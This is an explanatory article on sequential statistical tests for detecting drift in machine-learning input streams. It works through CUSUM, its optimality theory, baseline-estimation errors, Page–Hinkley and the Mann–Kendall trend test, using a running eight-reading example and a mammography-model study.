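# Sequential tests for monitoring machine-learning inputs: CUSUM, Mann–Kendall and anomaly likelihood compared

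## Detecting changes in a stream of model inputs

Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics concerned with detecting changes in a process while its data are still arriving. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces the subject to industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. Anyone who runs a trained machine-learning model now faces the same problem. An input stream is the sequence of inputs (loan applications, photographs, prompts), or of numbers computed from them, that the model receives over time. Developers fit the model to data from an earlier period. If the stream comes to differ from those data, the model's predictions may become unreliable without any outward sign.

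Three methods for monitoring a live stream differ mainly in what information they use from each reading. CUSUM (cumulative sum) adds up small deviations from normal until the total is too large to attribute to chance. The Mann–Kendall test uses only the order of the readings, counting how often a later one is higher than an earlier one. Anomaly likelihood uses a forecaster to predict each reading and compares the forecaster's recent errors with its longer record of errors.

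### What a monitor watches, and why

The correct answers needed to score a deployed model's predictions, called labels, often arrive too late, and some never arrive. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of late labels: a bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a chargeback, a subscription service learns that a customer has left only after a period of inactivity, and a lender learns of a default months after granting the loan. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) points out that in credit and medical screening, outcomes become known only for the people the model accepted, so part of the evidence about its mistakes is missing.

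Inputs are available as soon as the model runs, even when labels are missing. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes changes in the data as a common stand-in for performance in that case. The stand-in is imperfect because input changes are only weakly linked to lost accuracy. Many operators have no monitoring plan. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after deployment.

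The simplest monitor tracks raw features, such as applicants' incomes or the share of missing values in a column. Its alarms are easy to trace because each belongs to a particular feature. Where the raw inputs are private or unwieldy, engineers monitor summaries instead. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system for a productivity suite with hundreds of millions of users, whose prompts the engineers may not read. A language model inside the protected environment classifies each interaction along 21 dimensions, including the user's intent and the formality of the language. Scheduled jobs total the results every day, and the engineers compare those totals with the data they use to test the product.

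A third option is to use the model's embedding of each input, which is the list of numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its output. Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020), in *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, took embeddings from the layer just before an image classifier's output, averaged them over batches of 16 images, and measured how far each average was from the average for the training images. This gave them one number per batch to monitor. In a companion paper, *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) monitored a simpler quantity, the classifier's confidence in its predicted class.

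Reducing inputs to a summary discards information, sometimes including all evidence of a change. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, proves that if a summary has the same distribution before and after a change, a test that uses only the summary detects the change no more often than it raises a false alarm. One of Song's examples comes from a study that recorded which of 96 people came near one another each day. Two days can have the same number of meeting pairs but no pair in common, so monitoring only the daily count would miss a complete change in who meets whom.

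### Kinds of change

A monitor needs reference data that the analyst takes to be normal, such as a held-out test set or an earlier period in which the model performed acceptably. The choice of reference data affects how alarms should be interpreted. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a study of how to evaluate AI systems in closed-loop operation, ran a drift detector on 45 stretches of data free of injected faults, using reference data from only one of the experiment's three levels of demand. The detector raised no alarm on the 15 stretches at that level, but it raised an alarm on 29 of the other 30, where conditions differed from the reference. It would therefore be misleading to count all 29 as false alarms and report a false-alarm rate of 64%.

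The change point is the time at which the distribution of the stream changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation between inputs and correct outputs stays the same. Dolin and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose patients become demographically different while the same symptoms still indicate the same disease. In concept drift, the relation itself changes, and an input monitor cannot detect this if the inputs keep their old distribution. A change in the input distribution does not establish covariate shift, because the relation may have changed too. Leest and colleagues describe a music service on which recorded listening drops. Users may be listening less, or a database join may have failed and filled their activity counts with zeros, in which case a recorded zero no longer predicts what it used to.

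Changes also differ in shape. A single outlier may deserve investigation but leaves the distribution unchanged. A lasting step moves the stream to a new level. In a slow trend, the level changes little by little, so no single moment separates old from new. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) therefore gives each drift a start and an end, which coincide when the change is abrupt. It also separates incremental drift, in which one distribution evolves continuously, from gradual drift, in which readings from the old and new distributions mix during a transition. Some changes are temporary. In several of their simulations, Ackerman and colleagues fed a digit classifier a digit that was absent from its training data and withdrew it after 15 batches, which gives a slow detector little time to react.

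The examples so far involve changes in the stream's level, but its spread can change instead. If a feature's readings begin to scatter twice as widely around the same mean, monitoring the mean provides little evidence of the change. A change in correlation is harder to detect. Suppose two features each follow a standard normal distribution throughout, but are independent at first and correlated later. Because neither feature's own distribution changes, Song's result implies that no monitor of just one feature can detect the change. A monitor of their product can, because the product's average is zero before the change and equals the correlation afterwards.

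A stream can also change only in how its readings are ordered in time. Song describes a stream in which every reading follows the same standard normal distribution throughout, but the dependence of each reading on the previous one changes. For example, independent readings might be followed by readings that stay high for a while and then stay low. A histogram of the values would look the same in both periods, so the change can be detected only by looking at pairs of neighbouring readings.

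### False alarms against delay

A detector's performance is measured by its average run length (ARL) and its detection delay. The ARL is the expected number of observations before an alarm. Unless otherwise stated, it refers to a stream in which nothing has changed, so a high ARL means few false alarms. The detection delay is the number of observations between the change point and the alarm. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, treat a high ARL and a short delay as competing objectives.

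The rule, which goes back to Walter Shewhart, raises an alarm as soon as a reading falls outside fixed limits, commonly three standard deviations either side of the mean. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, about 0.27% of them fall outside by chance, which gives an ARL of about 370. If the mean then rises by one standard deviation, each new reading has only a 2.3% chance of crossing a limit, and the expected wait is about 44 readings. Narrowing the limits to two standard deviations cuts the wait to about 6 readings, but also the ARL to 22. Halme and Koivunen say the rule is slow to detect small changes because it uses only the latest reading.

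Methods that use earlier readings detect changes sooner at the same false-alarm rate, but making false alarms rarer still increases their delay. Halme and Koivunen simulated a rise of half a standard deviation and found that the worst-case average delay of CUSUM increases linearly with the natural logarithm of the average run length (ARL) between false alarms. The slope in their example is 8, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 18 observations to the delay.

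The right balance between false alarms and delay depends on what an alarm triggers. Ackerman and colleagues argue that an ARL of 100 may be far too low if each alarm leads to retraining a model, and that 5,000 may be more suitable. On a service that tests 10,000 inputs a day, an ARL of 100 would produce about a hundred false alarms daily. *KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark for auditing clinical risk models, includes a CUSUM monitor of fairness between patient groups. At one setting, the monitor detected 40 of 48 injected shifts, after about 3,000 patients on average, and raised 27 false alarms. A higher threshold removed the false alarms in one group of patients, but a degraded model then scored more of those patients before the monitor detected the problem.

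The ARL is an average, so a high ARL does not rule out an early false alarm. If each observation independently has a one in a thousand chance of causing a false alarm, the ARL is 1,000, but the chance of a false alarm within the first 1,000 observations is 63%, and over an endless stream a false alarm is certain. An analyst can instead cap the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but this makes detection slower. Saha and Ramdas show that when the analyst knows neither the old distribution nor the new one, such a cap makes the average delay infinite under mild conditions, because there is always some chance that the detector never fires.

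### Why an ordinary test cannot simply be repeated

An ordinary statistical test for whether a sample departs from a reference assumes a single sample of a size fixed in advance. If the test is run every hour at the 5% level, it wrongly reports a change in 5% of the hourly samples in which there is none.

Ackerman and colleagues show how repeated testing raises the false-alarm rate. They split 100 independent readings from an unchanged distribution into five blocks of 20 and test each block at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of raising no alarm, so the chance of no alarm across all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The procedure as a whole therefore has a false-alarm rate of about 23%.

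A monitor would more naturally test all the readings so far each time a new one arrives. The same paper reports 10,000 simulated runs of this procedure, with tests after the 20th reading, the 21st and so on up to the 100th. At least one of the 81 tests raised a false alarm in 23% of the runs, which is by coincidence the same figure as for the five blocks. If the tests had been independent, the figure would have been 98.4%. Successive tests share most of their data and tend to agree, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

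Running each of the five tests at the 1% level brings the chance of no false alarm back to 95%, but this simple remedy requires a known number of tests, which a stream doesn't have. One could give each new test a smaller share of the total 5%, but Song notes that the shares must eventually become tiny, so tests started late need very strong evidence to raise an alarm.

Searching for the change point also repeats the test, though less obviously, because it tests many candidate points. In simulations with 120 observations, Song set thresholds that gave about 5% false alarms when the analyst chose one candidate change point beforehand. Applying the same thresholds to the best of 73 candidates raised the false-alarm rate to 30–51%, depending on the method and the number of features. Thresholds computed for the whole search brought the rate back to about 5%.

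Sequential methods set their thresholds to account for repeated testing, but this makes them slower to detect changes. Ackerman and colleagues compared a test repeated on a sliding window with a sequential procedure whose threshold rises over time, using 15 image streams in which one kind of picture gradually replaced another. With one of their two distance measures, the repeated test took an average of 14.3 batches to detect the change, and the sequential procedure took 19.6. The repeated test raised false alarms on two of the 15 streams, and the sequential procedure raised none. With the other measure, the difference in delay was about the same, but the repeated test raised false alarms much more often.

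*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested five common drift detectors under continuous monitoring. The population stability index, a widely used measure of the difference between two histograms, produced frequent false alarms on small batches and became stable only above roughly 200 samples per batch.

### Eight readings

A short stream makes the methods easy to check by hand. Its readings are standardised, which means that the analyst has subtracted the mean of the reference data from each and divided by their standard deviation. If prompts in the reference data averaged 50 words per hour of traffic, with a standard deviation of 10 between hours, an hour with an average of 71 words would become 2.1. The eight readings, in order of arrival, are:

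0.2, −0.4, 1.3, 0.9, 1.6, 0.7, 2.1, 1.5

None of the values lies beyond three standard deviations, so Shewhart's rule raises no alarm. Yet the values drift upward, from an average of 0.5 over the first four to almost 1.5 over the last four. Reversing the list would turn this rise into a fall without changing the mean, spread or largest value, so a summary that ignores order cannot show the direction of the drift.

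An analyst who had planned to test the mean of exactly eight independent, normally distributed readings would have grounds for an alarm, because the mean is 0.99, or 2.8 times its standard deviation if nothing has changed. An analyst who ran the same test after every reading would have crossed the usual 5% limit at the seventh, but the risk of a false alarm over seven tests would exceed 5%. Leaving out the first two readings, which show no obvious shift, would make the evidence look stronger, but the analyst would be choosing the starting point after seeing the data. Eight readings are also too few to tell whether the stream stepped up once, at the third reading, or has been rising throughout.

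## How CUSUM accumulates evidence of a shift

E. S. Page, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, published CUSUM in 1954 as a way to decide when an industrial process needed correcting. This was a few years after the publication of Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which chooses between two hypotheses by adding up the evidence for one against the other and stops when the total crosses an upper or lower limit. On a monitored stream, the early readings are normal and a change may come at any later time, so the analyst does not know where to start adding. Page's method restarts the sum whenever the total does not support a change.

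### From likelihood ratios to a running sum

Suppose readings before the change have probability density f₀ and readings after it have density f₁. The likelihood ratio of a reading x is f₁(x)/f₀(x), and a ratio of 3 means the reading is three times as probable under the new distribution as under the old. For independent readings, the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. CUSUM therefore uses the natural logarithm of the ratio, ℓ(x) = log[f₁(x)/f₀(x)].

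The average value of ℓ is negative before the change and positive after it. As Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of the field, explain, a running total of ℓ tends to fall until the change point and to rise from then on. Its lowest point so far is a natural estimate of when the change happened, and its height above that point measures the evidence. CUSUM computes this height one reading at a time:

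Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ℓ(xₜ)), with W₀ = 0

W is the height of the running total above its lowest point so far, so it is zero at each new low and never negative. It is also the largest total from any starting point, so computing it amounts to searching over all possible change points. The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold.

The formula works for any two distributions the analyst can write down. If 2% of a column's values are missing in the reference data and an engineer wants to detect a rise to 6%, each missing value adds log 3, or 1.10, and each present value subtracts 0.042. For a standardised feature whose spread may double around an unchanged mean, ℓ(x) is 0.375x² − 0.693, so a reading two standard deviations from the mean in either direction is evidence of the change, while a reading at the mean is evidence against it.

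The best-known version of CUSUM detects a rise in the mean of normally distributed readings. Take standardised readings whose mean is 0 before the change and δ after it, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout. Apart from a constant that they share, the logarithms of the two densities are −x²/2 and −(x − δ)²/2. Subtracting the first from the second gives

ℓ(x) = δx − δ²/2 = δ(x − δ/2)

Dividing by δ changes the scale of the sum but not the timing of its alarms, provided the analyst divides the threshold by δ as well. The result is

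Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), with k = δ/2

and an alarm when Sₜ reaches the threshold h. The reference value k lies halfway between the old mean and the new one. A reading above this midpoint is more probable under the new distribution and raises the sum, and a reading below it lowers the sum.

The reset to zero keeps a long normal period from delaying the detection of a later change. If k is 0.5, a sum without the reset falls by an average of 0.5 per reading during normal operation. After 100 normal readings, it is near −50. A shift of one standard deviation then raises it by an average of 0.5 per reading, so it takes about another 100 readings to return to zero.

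Without a reset, a CUSUM chart can miss a shift, as in an example from Maghsoodloo's (2013) lecture notes, *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*. The 35 hourly readings come from a process with an ideal mean of 12, where a mean of 13 would be unacceptable. The first 30 readings average a little under 12, and the last five average 14.4. Maghsoodloo uses the older form of the chart, which subtracts 12 and an allowance of 0.5 from each reading, adds up the results without a reset, and raises an alarm if the total passes 8.1. The early readings lower the total so much that it ends at −13.6, and the chart raises no alarm. With the reset and the same two settings, the total is zero at the 30th reading and reaches 9.5 at the 35th, which raises the alarm.

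### The eight readings again

The calculation below applies CUSUM to the eight readings introduced earlier, with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Reading | x | x − 0.5 | Total without reset | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
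| 8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 5.1 |

The eighth reading takes the sum to 5.1 and raises the alarm. With h = 4, the alarm would have come at the seventh reading. Because the target shift here is one standard deviation, S is also a log-likelihood ratio. Its final value means that the last six readings are e^5.1, or about 164, times as probable if the mean rose to 1 at the third reading as they are if it never rose. CUSUM uses the starting point that most favours a shift, and the published run lengths for a given h already allow for this.

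The last zero also estimates the change point, here between the second and third readings, but this estimate can be quite inaccurate. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook on quality control, gives an example with 15 simulated readings whose mean rises by 1.3 standard deviations at the eighth. CUSUM with the same k and h raises an alarm at the 12th, although no single reading lies outside the three-standard-deviation limits. But the sum was last at zero after the first reading, so the estimated change point is six readings too early.

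To detect a fall as well, the analyst runs a second, lower sum, max(0, S⁻ₜ₋₁ − xₜ − k), and raises an alarm when either sum reaches h. The lower sum stays at zero for all eight readings. The upper sum detects readings that stay above normal, whether or not they are still rising. If the same readings arrived in reverse order, the values would be falling, but the upper sum would still reach 5.1 at the sixth.

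### Run lengths, and the cost of a wrong target

The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and delay. The statistical-software company SAS publishes ARLs for independent, normally distributed readings. With k = 0.5 they are:

| h | No change, one-sided | No change, two-sided | After a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 168 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 931 | 465 | 10.4 |

Running both sums doubles the rate of false alarms and therefore halves the ARL. The last column follows almost directly from the formula, because each reading after a shift of one standard deviation adds 0.5 on average. A sum that starts at zero then needs about 8 readings to reach 4 and about 10 to reach 5.

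The two-sided CUSUM with h = 5 detects this shift about four times as fast as Shewhart's rule and raises fewer false alarms. But Shewhart's rule detects large shifts faster. According to the textbook chapter, it takes 2.0 readings on average to detect a shift of three standard deviations, while CUSUM takes 2.6, so operators often run both.

The same chapter describes a head start, in which both sums begin at h/2 instead of zero. It is meant for restarts when the operator has reason to suspect that the last repair failed. With h = 5, it cuts the average wait for a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 readings to 6.35 and lowers the two-sided ARL only from 465 to 430. On the eight readings, the alarm would come one reading earlier.

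The analyst has to choose k before knowing how large the shift will be. SAS's figures include two designs with nearly the same false-alarm rate, one aimed at a shift of half a standard deviation and the other at a shift of two standard deviations. The table gives the average number of readings to an alarm for both designs and, from the textbook chapter, for Shewhart's rule.

| True shift (standard deviations) | CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 8 | CUSUM, k = 1, h = 2.5 | Shewhart's rule |
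|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | 358 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 28.8 | 67.8 | 155 |
| 1 | 11.4 | 13.4 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Setting k for too large a shift can delay detection more than setting it for too small a shift. If the true shift is smaller than k, the sum still falls on average after the change, and the alarm is raised only after a chance run of high readings. Setting k for too small a shift adds only a couple of readings to an already short delay. An engineer unsure how large the shift will be therefore has some reason to set k for the smallest shift that matters.

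When a shift is very small, the range of good thresholds is narrow. Xie and colleagues show a simulated stream whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at reading 500, which is too small a change to see on a plot. With a threshold of 2 on the log-likelihood scale, CUSUM raised an alarm 60 readings after the change. It would have raised a false alarm at reading 112 with a threshold of 1.

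### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Any detector can react faster if it is allowed more false alarms, so optimality has to be judged at a fixed ARL. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, asked which detector has the shortest worst-case delay among all those whose ARL is at least some number γ. The worst case is taken over both the change point and the readings before it. For CUSUM, it occurs when those readings leave the sum at zero just as the change arrives.

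Lorden proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the ratio of its worst-case average delay to the smallest delay any rule can achieve tends to 1 as γ tends to infinity. Both delays grow like (log γ)/D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ℓ per reading after the change. For a normal mean shift, D is δ²/2. With δ = 0.5, D is 1/8, which explains the slope of 8 in Halme and Koivunen's simulation. With δ = 1, the slope should be 2. SAS's figures match this, since raising h from 4 to 5 increases the natural logarithm of the ARL by 1.02 and the delay by 2.0 readings.

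Lorden's theorem leaves open whether some other rule does better at an ARL of 500. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, settled this by proving that CUSUM minimises Lorden's worst-case delay exactly, at every ARL. Xie and colleagues add that the exact result is for a slightly modified sum, max(0, Wₜ₋₁) + ℓ(xₜ), which resets before adding the new reading instead of after. At any positive threshold, the two forms raise an alarm at the same reading.

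Both theorems assume that the readings are independent, that their distribution changes abruptly and permanently from f₀ to f₁, and that the analyst knows both densities. Input streams often violate all these assumptions, and autocorrelation can be especially damaging to the false-alarm rate. The theorems do not apply to a slow trend, because it has no single f₁.

Whether CUSUM is optimal also depends on how one measures delay. Xie and colleagues report that Shewhart's rule maximises the chance of an alarm at the reading where the change occurs. Moshe Pollak's measure averages the delay over the histories that have not yet caused a false alarm, instead of taking the worst of them. Under that measure, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure can be slightly faster than CUSUM if it begins from a suitable value. This procedure sums the likelihood ratios over all possible starting points, whereas CUSUM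 takes the largest. The leading term of the delay, log γ divided by D, is the same for both.

### Estimated baselines and outliers

The ARLs above assume that the analyst knows the normal mean and standard deviation. In practice, both are estimated from reference data, and CUSUM adds up any error in the baseline along with the evidence of a shift. If the estimated mean is a quarter of a standard deviation too low, every normal reading looks too high by that amount. The one-sided ARL at h = 5 then drops from 931 to 142, according to SAS's figures for a shift of that size, even though nothing in the stream has changed.

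An error that large is unlikely with a decent reference sample, but smaller errors also matter. The typical error in a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. Menelaus, a Python library of drift detectors, estimates CUSUM's baseline from 30 readings by default. With that many readings, a standard approximation implies that a typical error in the direction that makes false alarms more frequent would reduce the ARL from 931 to about 220. The ARL would fall to about 410 with 100 readings and about 710 with 1,000. An error in the other direction makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. Underestimating the standard deviation by 10% also lowers the ARL, to about 390.

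Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, simulated this problem for a CUSUM with a nominal ARL of 100. The actual ARL varied substantially from one reference sample to another, even with 1,000 reference readings. They also show that adjusting the threshold so that the ARL averages 100 over all possible reference samples makes matters slightly worse. A few samples give extremely long run lengths and pull the average up, so the adjusted threshold is lower and more operators get short run lengths.

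Their own remedy uses the bootstrap, which treats the reference data as a stand-in for the unknown distribution. The analyst resamples the reference data many times, re-estimates the baseline from each resample, and records how far the threshold calculated from that baseline falls below the one needed for the target ARL. Raising the real threshold enough to cover most of these shortfalls gives, for example, a 90% chance that the true ARL is at least 100. In their simulations, this increases the detection delay modestly.

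The amount of reference data needed depends on the guarantee the operator wants. Jones-Farmer, Champ and Rigdon (2004), in *The Run Length Distribution of the CUSUM Chart with Estimated Parameters*, show how to approximate the run lengths for a given reference sample. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) studies a CUSUM for the ratio of two measurements in short production runs and simulates reference samples of 25, 50 and 100 groups of readings. It recommends at least 100 groups when the run length has to meet a firm target, which means at least 500 readings in the case it plots, where each group holds five.

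Outliers cause a different kind of error, because CUSUM doesn't limit how much one reading can contribute to the sum. When k = 0.5 and h = 5, a single value of 5.5 raises an alarm from zero. A value of 4 leaves the sum at 3.5, which takes about seven normal readings to return to zero. If the second of the eight readings had been a glitch of 4.0 instead of −0.4, the alarm would have come at the fifth reading. A low outlier can erase real evidence. For example, a seventh reading of −3 would have reset the sum from 2.5 to zero.

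Capping the readings limits how much any one of them can add to the sum. With a cap of 3, no reading can add more than 2.5, so an alarm at h = 5 takes at least two readings. The analyst then has to recompute the ARL for the capped readings. Replacing readings with their ranks also limits each one's contribution.

### When the new distribution is unknown

CUSUM requires a specific post-change distribution f₁, which operators seldom know in advance. The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) method instead fits f₁ to the data. For each possible starting point of the change, it finds the parameters that make the readings since then most probable, and it keeps the largest log-likelihood ratio. For a shift in a normal mean, the best-fitting new mean over the latest m readings is their average, and the log-likelihood ratio is the square of their sum divided by 2m.

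For the eight readings, the best choice is again the last six. Their sum is 8.1, so the GLR statistic is 8.1²/12, or 5.5, and the estimated new mean is 1.35. The statistic exceeds CUSUM's 5.1 because GLR fits the shift to the data. This fitting also raises the statistic when nothing has changed, so GLR needs a higher threshold for the same ARL.

GLR also takes more computation. Xie and colleagues note that the statistic generally cannot be updated from its previous value, so the monitor has to keep old readings and repeat the search. If only a few post-change distributions are plausible, running an ordinary CUSUM for each gives the same answer with less computation. Otherwise, analysts usually compromise by searching only a window of recent readings. The window has to be long enough for the evidence to reach the threshold. A shift of half a standard deviation yields about 0.125 units per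 reading, so a threshold of 7 needs at least 56 readings. Alternatively, the analyst can choose weights for many possible shifts and average the likelihood ratio over them. This mixture method is asymptotically optimal for almost any choice of weights.

These methods still assume that the analyst knows f₀. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, reverses the usual problem by fixing an acceptable detection delay for one particular post-change distribution and then trying to minimise the frequency of false alarms. This suits an operator who can describe the failure better than the normal state.

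For images or text, nobody can write down either density, but a classifier can learn their ratio. Ramazyan, Derkach and Hushchyn (2026), in *Change Point Detection with Generative Models*, train a classifier to tell readings in one window from readings in the next. If the classifier assigns probability p to a reading being from the later window, and the two windows are the same size, then p/(1 − p) estimates the likelihood ratio. The logarithm of this estimate could replace ℓ in CUSUM. The classifier would have to score only inputs that arrived after its training, because it can memorise its training examples, and on those the sum would rise even if nothing had changed.

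Short windows locate a change precisely but give the classifier too little data, which makes its scores noisy. Ramazyan and colleagues fit a generative model to each window and train the classifier on a larger number of artificial readings from that model. In their experiments on simulated data and motion-sensor recordings, this improved detection enough for simple classifiers to outperform deep-learning methods. The artificial readings contain no information beyond the original window and the generative model's assumptions, so the improvement probably comes from smoothing. The experiments were offline, with the method looking for peaks in a score after the whole series had arrived, so they give no ARL or detection delay for a CUSUM built on learned ratios.

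If CUSUM uses the true densities, a threshold of b on the log-likelihood scale guarantees an ARL of at least e^b. For b = 5, this bound is 148, well below the actual ARL of 931 for a normal mean shift. This guarantee does not hold for a learned ratio, so the operator has to set the threshold by running the detector on reference data not used in training.

### The Page–Hinkley variant

Many drift-detection libraries include the Page–Hinkley test, which needs no separate baseline. Menelaus's documentation, which cites a 1971 paper by David Hinkley, describes a version that subtracts the running mean and a small allowance from each reading, adds up the results, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds its lowest value so far by more than a threshold. Replacing the running mean with a fixed baseline mean would make this exactly the one-sided CUSUM.

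The running mean is convenient for a new stream, but it moves with any change in the data, so the test measures only part of that change. On the eight readings, the running mean climbs from 0.2 to 0.99. With an allowance of 0.5, the Page–Hinkley statistic ends at 0.9, while CUSUM reaches 5.1. The difference is small if a shift follows a long stable period, because the running mean then moves slowly. If the shift comes soon after the start, or the drift is gradual, the Page–Hinkley statistic can stay well below the threshold.

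Default settings are worth checking with either method. Menelaus's Page–Hinkley detector has a default allowance of 0.01 and threshold of 20, in the units of the data. If a feature is a proportion between 0 and 1, the sum would take more than 200 readings to reach that threshold after a shift of 0.1. The library's CUSUM detector has a default allowance of 0.005 and threshold of 5, although one line of the documentation gives the default threshold as 50. If both settings are in standard deviations, a two-sided CUSUM with a threshold of 5 would raise a false alarm about every 20 readings on normal data, because such a small allowance barely pulls the sums back down.

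### A test on mammography software

In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024) tested the two-sided CUSUM on the performance of medical AI. They ran three experiments, each with an abrupt change on a known day, and repeated each one many times.

In the first simulation, they drew a daily performance score from a normal distribution whose mean fell from 0.86 to 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With k = 0.6 and h = 4, CUSUM took 26.5 days on average to detect the fall and raised a false alarm about every 404 days. With k = 1 and h = 5, false alarms came about 62,500 days apart, but the delay grew to 424 days. The fall is 0.6 standard deviations, so the half-shift rule would set k at 0.3, and both values they tried are tuned to larger shifts. By the approximation used above for the baseline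 errors, a CUSUM with k = 0.3 could match the false-alarm rate of the slowest setting and detect the fall in about 50 days.

The second experiment replaced the artificial score with the accuracy of a small neural network on simulated data, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The mean and standard deviation matched those of the first experiment. The detection delays were similar, but false alarms were much more frequent. At k = 1 and h = 5, they came about 9,900 days apart, less than a sixth of the earlier interval. This is probably because daily AUC values are not exactly normal. A CUSUM's false alarms depend heavily on how often extreme values occur, while its delay depends mostly on the mean.

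For the third experiment, Prathapan and colleagues ran a prize-winning cancer-detection model on screening mammograms from 12,800 patients without cancer. Each simulated run had 60 days of 100 original exams a day, followed by 60 days in which a median filter smoothed the images. The CUSUM monitored the model's daily specificity, the share of cancer-free exams that the model correctly clears, rather than the images or any summary of them. The filter raised specificity from 0.837 to 0.876. Computing specificity requires knowing which patients have no cancer, so the experiment tests a performance monitor with immediate labels.

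The rise was about 1.6 standard deviations of the daily figure, and CUSUM detected it quickly. With k = 0.5, the average delay was 3.1 days at h = 4 and 4.1 days at h = 5, and the estimated time between false alarms was 285 and 990 days, respectively. With k = 1, the delays were longer, at 7.1 and 8.9 days, but false alarms were rarer, with an estimated 14,979 days between them at h = 4 and none at h = 5.

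The delays are more reliable than the long false-alarm intervals. No run had more than 60 days before the change, so Prathapan and colleagues estimated the intervals by dividing the total days watched by the number of false alarms. A thousand runs give at most 60,000 days before the change, so the estimate of 14,979 days is based on about four false alarms. The runs also overlap heavily, because each used 12,000 of the same 12,800 exams in a different order.

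## How Mann–Kendall and other rank tests work on a stream

The Mann–Kendall test detects a trend by comparing every pair of readings in a sample and counting how often the later one is higher. Because it uses only the order of the values, it doesn't require normally distributed data or an estimate of the baseline mean and standard deviation. Henry Mann published the test in 1945, and it is closely related to the correlation coefficient that Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938. Hydrologists and climate scientists use it widely on records of fixed length. Adapting it to a stream that keeps growing is awkward enough that statisticians have built other rank methods specifically for sequential use.

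### Counting pairs

The Mann–Kendall statistic S is the number of pairs of readings in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower. Tied pairs count as zero. The table compares each of the eight readings used earlier with those before it.

| Reading | x | Earlier readings below it | Earlier readings above it | Difference | Running S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
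| 2 | −0.4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2 | 0 | +2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 4 | 0 | +4 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 5 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 6 | 0 | +6 | 11 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 5 | 2 | +3 | 14 |

Of the 28 pairs, 21 rise and 7 fall, so S = 14. Kendall's tau is S divided by the number of pairs, here 14/28 = 0.5. Tau ranges from −1, when every reading is lower than the one before it, to 1, when every reading is higher.

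To judge whether 14 is unusual, the analyst needs to know how much S varies when there is no trend. If the readings are independent and come from a single continuous distribution, every ordering of them is equally likely. The jth reading is then equally likely to take any rank among the first j, whatever the order of the earlier ones. Its contribution to S has a mean of zero and a variance of (j² − 1)/3. The contributions are independent, so their variances add up to

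Var(S) = n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/18

For large samples, S is approximately normal, and the test statistic is

Z = (S − 1)/√Var(S) if S > 0, 0 if S = 0, and (S + 1)/√Var(S) if S < 0

as *The effects of climate and catchment characteristic change on streamflow*, a study of a tributary of the Yellow River, sets out. The 1 is a continuity correction. Without ties, S can change only in steps of 2, and moving it half a step towards zero improves the match with the smooth normal curve.

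For the eight readings, the variance is 65.3 and the standard deviation 8.08, so Z is 13/8.08, or 1.61. The approximate two-sided p-value is 0.11, so the test raises no alarm at the 5% level.

Eight values are few for a normal approximation. Statistics How To's *Mann Kendall Trend Test* recommends at least 8 to 10. The approximation happens to be close in this example, where counting all 40,320 orderings of the eight values gives an exact p-value of 0.109. It is much worse for extreme results. If all eight readings had risen in order, the exact p-value would be about 0.00005, while the normal approximation gives 0.0008. An operator who wants few false alarms on a stream has to work with very small probabilities, so the exact distribution is safer for short samples.

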